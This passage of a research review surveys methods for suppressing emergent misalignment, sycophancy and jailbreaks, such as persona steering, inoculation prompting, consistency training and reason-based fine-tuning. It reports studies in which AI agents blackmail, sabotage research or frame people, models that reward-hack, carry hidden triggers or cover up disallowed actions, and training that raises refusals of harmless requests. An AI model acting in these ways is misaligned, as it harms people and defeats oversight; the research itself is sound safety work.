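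In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data full of sycophancy or hallucination to test the method. Models fine-tuned without steering scored 89% to 100% for the trait in their training data. The table shows the scores with the strongest steering tested.

| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
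| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

The effect is in the right direction, but only sycophancy in Llama fell by more than half. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed in any of the models, but refusals of harmful requests changed in ways that were hard to predict. With the hallucination vector, the success rate of one set of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. With the sycophancy vector, Qwen2.5-14B's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one benchmark, although it improved slightly on a second. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the smaller changes may be noise.

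These experiments tested traits that appear openly in the training data, not misalignment that spreads from one topic to another. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested preventative steering on emergent misalignment, and it reduced misalignment less than their penalty did for the same loss of narrow behavior. The example with u and p suggests this is because adding the persona also supplies part of the bad financial advice, so the model learns less of both the persona and the narrow behavior.

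### Restoring the helpful assistant

Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens a good persona. In the December 2025 follow-up, OpenAI found that many of the SAE features that had become less active in GPT-4o were related to answering questions and giving advice. The most weakened feature normally responds strongly to the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a conversation. Steering the models to strengthen this feature reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model tested, with less than 1% of answers incoherent.

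That repair worked better than any of the ablations. Vetter and colleagues also found that bad advice weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity in open models, and that strengthening such features could substantially reduce misalignment.

Strengthening a bad persona makes a normal model misaligned, but weakening many of the assistant features has little such effect. OpenAI therefore describes the bad personas as drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protection against it. If this is right, training could still weaken the protection when only the bad persona is blocked. The penalty in *BLOCK-EM* covers both the strengthening of bad personas and the loss of protection, since it also applies when a feature in K⁻ becomes weaker.

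OpenAI's repair acts at run time, so it has to stay on. Strengthening the main assistant feature made answers clear and practical, while weakening it made them creative and whimsical, so a model with the feature permanently turned up might write dull fiction. Keeping the feature at its original level during fine-tuning could avoid this, and would test whether protecting the good persona works better than blocking the bad one.

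### How far the results reach

A developer who doesn't know which training data are bad needs a persona direction that works for all of them. The evidence conflicts on whether one exists. Nadaf found that persona subspaces for medicine, finance, sports and code overlapped hundreds of times more than expected by chance, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu's features transferred between datasets. But Drake and Eberstadt found only weak overlap between the persona directions from four kinds of bad data, and ablating the direction derived from insecure code had no effect on the model trained on medical advice.

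Part of the conflict comes from how they measure overlap. Drake and Eberstadt first whiten the activations, which discounts directions that vary a lot for any input. Whitening reduced the similarity between their finance and sports personas from 0.57 to 0.04. Nadaf's figures don't include this correction. The penalty's transfer is stronger evidence for a shared persona because it concerns behavior, but it comes from one model and mostly from bad-advice datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions whether persona-based explanations generalize, because they depend heavily on particular training datasets.

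The experiments that block a persona during training also cover few models. Nadaf used one model with 14 billion parameters. Drake and Eberstadt intervened only on Qwen2.5 models with at most 32 billion parameters. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their method on two other models, both smaller than their main one. All are far smaller than the leading commercial models, and nobody knows whether larger models have more ways around a block.

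Emergent misalignment doesn't appear reliably. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Vetter and colleagues produced it in all four of their models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, but they used a single seed. Training on insecure code also doesn't always cause more misalignment than training on the educational version, which is the contrast that defined the phenomenon. When Nadaf fine-tuned on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

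*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also proposes a much simpler remedy, stopping training early. Its models usually mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, and stopping at that point avoided the misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of the task performance. This may not work everywhere, since 30% of answers in Nadaf's main experiment were already misaligned a quarter of the way through training.

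## Does changing the training data work better than erasing concepts?

Changing the training data has worked about as well as erasure, or better, in the few experiments that compare the two. It is also simpler, because the developer doesn't have to find the concept inside the model. But the improvement is often limited to situations like those in the new data, and some suppressed behavior returns when a prompt resembles the training examples.

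### Asking for the bad behavior during training

Inoculation prompting keeps the flawed training examples but adds an instruction that asks for the flaw. The developer drops the instruction before using the model. *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting Traits from LLMs During Training Can Suppress Them at Test-Time* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with math problems whose answers are all in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 carried both habits over to unrelated questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish afterwards but still often wrote in capitals. An instruction about capitals suppressed the capitals but not the Spanish.

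The likely reason is that a model already answering in Spanish because of the instruction has little left to learn about Spanish. This resembles preventative steering, which adds a persona vector during fine-tuning so that the weights don't have to change. With an instruction, the developer describes the trait in words instead of computing a direction.

The method also works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on three datasets: insecure code, answers that exploit flaws in how a task is graded, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The same instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions for all three. For insecure code, a control instruction with similar wording but no mention of bad code did not have this effect, so the instruction's meaning matters.

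The inoculated models still showed the narrow behavior without the instruction, unlike Nadaf's model after projection. Based on the earlier example with u and p, we would have expected the narrow behavior to be weaker. Tan and colleagues suggest that it remained because the instruction targets broad misalignment rather than the narrow trait. A model told to be evil presumably still has to learn how to write subtly insecure code.

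Drake and Eberstadt also used inoculation in their study of ablating a persona direction during fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-32B trained on insecure code with LoRA, inoculation lowered misalignment from 4.75% to 0.0% and raised the coherence of the model's code from 65% to 87%. Ablation lowered misalignment only to 1.6%, but that figure comes from a single training run, so the ranking could change.

Inoculation needs only a description of the unwanted behavior, and the description can be vague. Tan and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a secret marker appeared in the prompt, which also made it misaligned whenever the marker was present. An instruction that the assistant is evil when it sees "an unusual token" prevented most of the misalignment without identifying the marker. An eraser would have needed examples with and without the marker.

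### When the instruction is too weak or too strong

The instruction has to elicit the trait. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that elicit a trait more strongly before training also suppress it more afterwards. This requirement is a problem for models that already refuse harmful requests. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the first instructions often failed to elicit either bad medical advice or broader misalignment. The researchers generated ten rephrasings and kept the best one, which told the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor".

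An instruction can also be too strong. In a small test, Wichers and colleagues trained a model toward replies that were playful and brief. When they asked for brevity during training, the model still learned nearly all of the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. In some other cases, the instruction elicited more of a trait than the training target contained. Training then had to reduce the trait, so the model was predicted to end up with less of it than it started with. LEACE caused the same kind of overcorrection on Waterbirds, but with an instruction, the developer can check for it before training by measuring how the model responds.

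### Behavior that comes back

Inoculation creates a new correlation in the training data, because the bad behavior always follows an instruction. A model can fit these data by behaving badly only when given a similar instruction. Tan and colleagues found that other system prompts (standing instructions given before a conversation) could still bring out broad misalignment in inoculated models. Even "You write secure code" did so after training on insecure code. They call this surprising because that prompt wasn't used in training and contains no request for bad behavior.

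A test with neutral prompts would miss this. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues more generally that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. A hidden trigger may be tolerable if the developer controls the system prompt, but it is much worse in a model that anyone can download or instruct.

Inoculation is therefore better described as making a behavior conditional than as removing it. That is still useful if the condition is rare, but we can infer little from the zero result in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment about how the model behaves under prompts that resemble those used in training.

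### Answering alike with and without a cue

A model often answers correctly until the prompt contains a misleading cue. In consistency training, the developer writes each prompt with and without the cue and trains the model to respond to both versions in the same way. For sycophancy, one version might be a multiple-choice question, and the other might be the same question with a statement that the user likes answer A.

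This is invariance learning with constructed pairs. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the cue, whereas ordinary environments, such as photographs from two countries, differ in many ways. With ordinary environments, a method therefore has to infer which features are stable. Counterfactual invariance is also easy to test with prompts, because anyone can delete the sentence containing the cue. But the developer has to name the cue, as with erasure.

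Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions of the method. The first works on outputs. The model answers the clean prompt, and the developer then fine-tunes it to give that answer to the prompt with the cue. The second works on activations and minimizes

$$\mathbb E_{t,l}\,\big\|h_{t,l}(\text{prompt with cue})-h^{0}_{t,l}(\text{clean prompt})\big\|^2$$

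where h is the representation at token t and layer l, and h⁰ is the corresponding representation in the original model. The average covers only the text that both prompts share after the cue, because matching every position made training unstable.

The activation version is close to erasure. If the match were perfect, no probe of any kind could detect from those representations whether the user had given an opinion. But later layers could still attend to the user's words, which the loss doesn't cover.

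Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching activations would help. They copied the activations from the clean prompt into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it processed the prompt with the cue. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying them at a single layer raised the rate only to 65%.

### Matching outputs or matching activations

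Irpan and colleagues trained on three sets of questions and tested sycophancy on a fourth, MMLU. They also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play, to get a model to comply. Some kinds of jailbreak in the tests were absent from training. In the table, the jailbreak figures come from one of two test sets, and the harmless requests resemble jailbreaks.

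| | Before | Matching outputs | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 27B** | | | |
| Avoids the user's wrong answer | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Jailbreaks that succeed | 76.4% | 11.0% | 56.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 97.1% | 89.4% | 100.0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | | | |
| Avoids the user's wrong answer | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Jailbreaks that succeed | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
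| Harmless requests answered | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Matching outputs and matching activations work about equally well against sycophancy, but matching outputs is far more effective against jailbreaks. It also made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests, while matching activations had little effect on how often it refused them. Irpan and colleagues had expected matching activations to be either too hard to train or clearly better, and they say they were wrong.

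Their most informative result for erasure comes from a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B. Training on outputs raised the rate at which it avoided the user's wrong answer from 62.1% to 74.0%, while the representations of the two prompts moved further apart. So the model became less sycophantic even though the user's opinion was no harder to detect, and perhaps easier. Keeping the representations close together produced a similar gain, to 73.3%. At least for this cue, making the concept unreadable reduced its influence but wasn't necessary.

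The suggested answer is always wrong in these tests, so a model could also do well by treating a suggestion as evidence against an answer. The training pairs also contain only wrong suggestions, so training on them doesn't discourage this.

The source of the training answers matters too. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, Gemini became more sycophantic and its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

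### Training on the model's own mistakes

Even answers from the current model have a drawback, because the developer collects them once and the model may memorize their wording. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model write new responses throughout training. It responds to the prompt with the cue, and a frozen copy of the original model scores each token of that response as if the cue were absent:

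$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,\text{with cue})-\log\pi_0(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,\text{clean})$$

A large positive δ means that the model, with the cue, gave this token a much higher probability than the original model would have given it without the cue. Training reduces the average δ, so it corrects the responses that the cue currently produces.

On 6,000 new multiple-choice questions, models from three families chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after fine-tuning on fixed answers, and 8.1% with the new method. The new method also did better on harmful requests that were absent from training. Han and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each defended model, and the new method still blocked nearly 99% of the attacker's attempts. Fine-tuning on fixed answers sometimes damaged other abilities, in one case lowering a math benchmark score by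 28 points. The new method largely avoided this damage.

The sycophancy test again used the format of the training data and only wrong suggestions. A third experiment tested generalization better, because its training and test questions came from different subjects. The models had to mention a relevant safety fact that the user hadn't asked about, and a prompt that stated the fact replaced the clean prompt. The new method beat fine-tuning on fixed answers for two of three models and matched it for the third.

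### What else consistency training changes

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, by Africa and Mani, applied both of Irpan and colleagues' versions to models already fine-tuned to misbehave. The table shows the change in how often each bad behavior occurred, in percentage points. Each figure is an average over 20 training runs.

| Trained-in behavior | Matching outputs | Matching activations |
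|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is graded | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Scoring reviews by whether they mention ambiance | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy about greatest common divisors | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The first two rows show large and consistent improvements. The third row is the purest case of a spurious feature, and the two versions had opposite effects there, neither statistically significant. Sycophancy rose with both versions, but only the increase from matching activations was significant.

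Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with Irpan and colleagues' results to the models each study started with. Irpan and colleagues used normally trained models, whereas Africa and Mani used models that were already systematically sycophantic. Consistency training copies a model's behavior on clean prompts to prompts with a cue, so it helps only if that behavior is good. Across the consistency methods in Africa and Mani's study, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in Llama base models, which have not been trained as assistants, and hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions.

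That can't be the whole explanation, because in their own example of a clean prompt, the user asks for a greatest common divisor and gives no opinion to agree with. Perhaps the fine-tuned models had learned to praise and confirm regardless of the prompt. Africa and Mani do report that the sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise.

They also found that, as a side effect, consistency training made models comply more with harmful requests. The average compliance score on a benchmark of these requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113, which is still low, but it increased in 489 of 494 runs.

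Side effects like these are hard to predict. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), researchers trained models to have one trait and measured how others changed. None of their prediction methods, including asking Claude Opus 5.5, was accurate. In one model, much of the change didn't depend on which trait they trained and seemed to be general drift from fine-tuning. Some side effects are helpful. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* reports that training a model against one threat sometimes protected it against another.

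### Teaching reasons

Consistency training and erasure both require the developer to name a cue. Anthropic has tried to improve behavior in new situations without naming one. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things 22% of the time. The table shows the rate after fine-tuning on different data.

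| Training data | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with replies that discuss the model's values | about 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas, with much less data | about 1% |
| The same advice, without the final rewriting step | 19% |

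Every transcript in the first dataset shows the AI declining to do wrong in a situation very similar to the test, yet training on these transcripts hardly helped. Replies that explained the decision worked much better. One possible explanation is that a bare refusal fits many rules, including "avoid scenes like this one", and giving the reasons for it eliminates most of them.

The advice data are the most interesting because they differ so much from the test. In these data, the user faces the dilemma, and the model only talks about it, without using tools. About 3 million tokens of advice data worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The model trained on advice also misbehaved less on a broader automated assessment than the models trained on dilemmas.

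The last row suggests that most of the advice's benefit came from the content of the replies, not from the different setting. In the final step, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the advice worked no better than plain examples of good behavior in test-like dilemmas. The different setting still matters because it makes success on the dilemmas evidence of generalization.

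Training a model on cases like those in a test can make the test misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in a blackmail test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The two models differ in other ways too, so the dilemma training may not explain the whole difference.

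Training on stories and documents about well-behaved AIs also helped. In one experiment, training on these stories and documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In another, the improvement from constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The evidence comes from one company's tests of its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behavior in scenarios they didn't test.

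### Safety training that stays in the chat window

Good behavior learned through ordinary safety training can depend on a spurious feature. Kutasov and colleagues trace Claude 4's behavior in the dilemmas mainly to gaps in its safety data, which consisted almost entirely of plain conversations without tools. That data had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat, but the behavior it taught didn't carry over to agents that take actions. The model also behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so its good behavior partly depended on the name.

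MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Their model became misaligned after learning to cheat on programming tasks. Safety training on chat prompts made it behave well in chat tests, but it remained misaligned on agentic tasks.

Kutasov and colleagues partly remedied this by adding tool descriptions to the chat-based training tasks and making the system prompts more varied. Although the tools were never useful and the users' requests stayed the same, the models improved somewhat faster on the dilemmas. This resembles the Waterbirds result, in which a network learned to ignore backgrounds by training on many irrelevant ones. If tools appear in safety training without changing the right answer, the model is less likely to learn that their presence means different rules apply.

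The problem persists in more recent models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up disallowed actions.

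### Where the two approaches have met

In the closest comparisons, erasing concepts has mostly worked about as well as changing the data. Joint Subspace Estimation performed about as well as balanced sampling on Waterbirds, and SHIFT about as well as deleting gendered words from biographies. Inoculation did slightly better than ablation on insecure code. The clearest difference was between matching outputs and matching activations on jailbreaks, but matching activations only approximates erasure because it retrains the model. There are also few comparisons overall.

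Some of the most important comparisons between the two approaches are missing. Karvonen and Marks didn't compare their edit of race and gender with fine-tuning on résumés that differ only in the name. The studies that edit reward models didn't compare the edits with training on new preference data in which raters reject agreeable wrong answers. Kutasov and colleagues compared only datasets, so we don't know whether projecting out a persona would have helped with the dilemmas they used.

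The two approaches can also work together. COCA (concept concentration), a 2025 method, rewrites safety training data so that the model first identifies what might be harmful in a request and then decides how to respond. This is meant to separate harmful from harmless requests more simply in the model's representations, so that a linear edit can erase the harmful concept with less damage. Its developers report fewer successful jailbreaks, including kinds that were absent from training. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, explicit reasoning improved behavior without any erasure, so the fair baseline for COCA is a model trained on the rewritten data without the edit.
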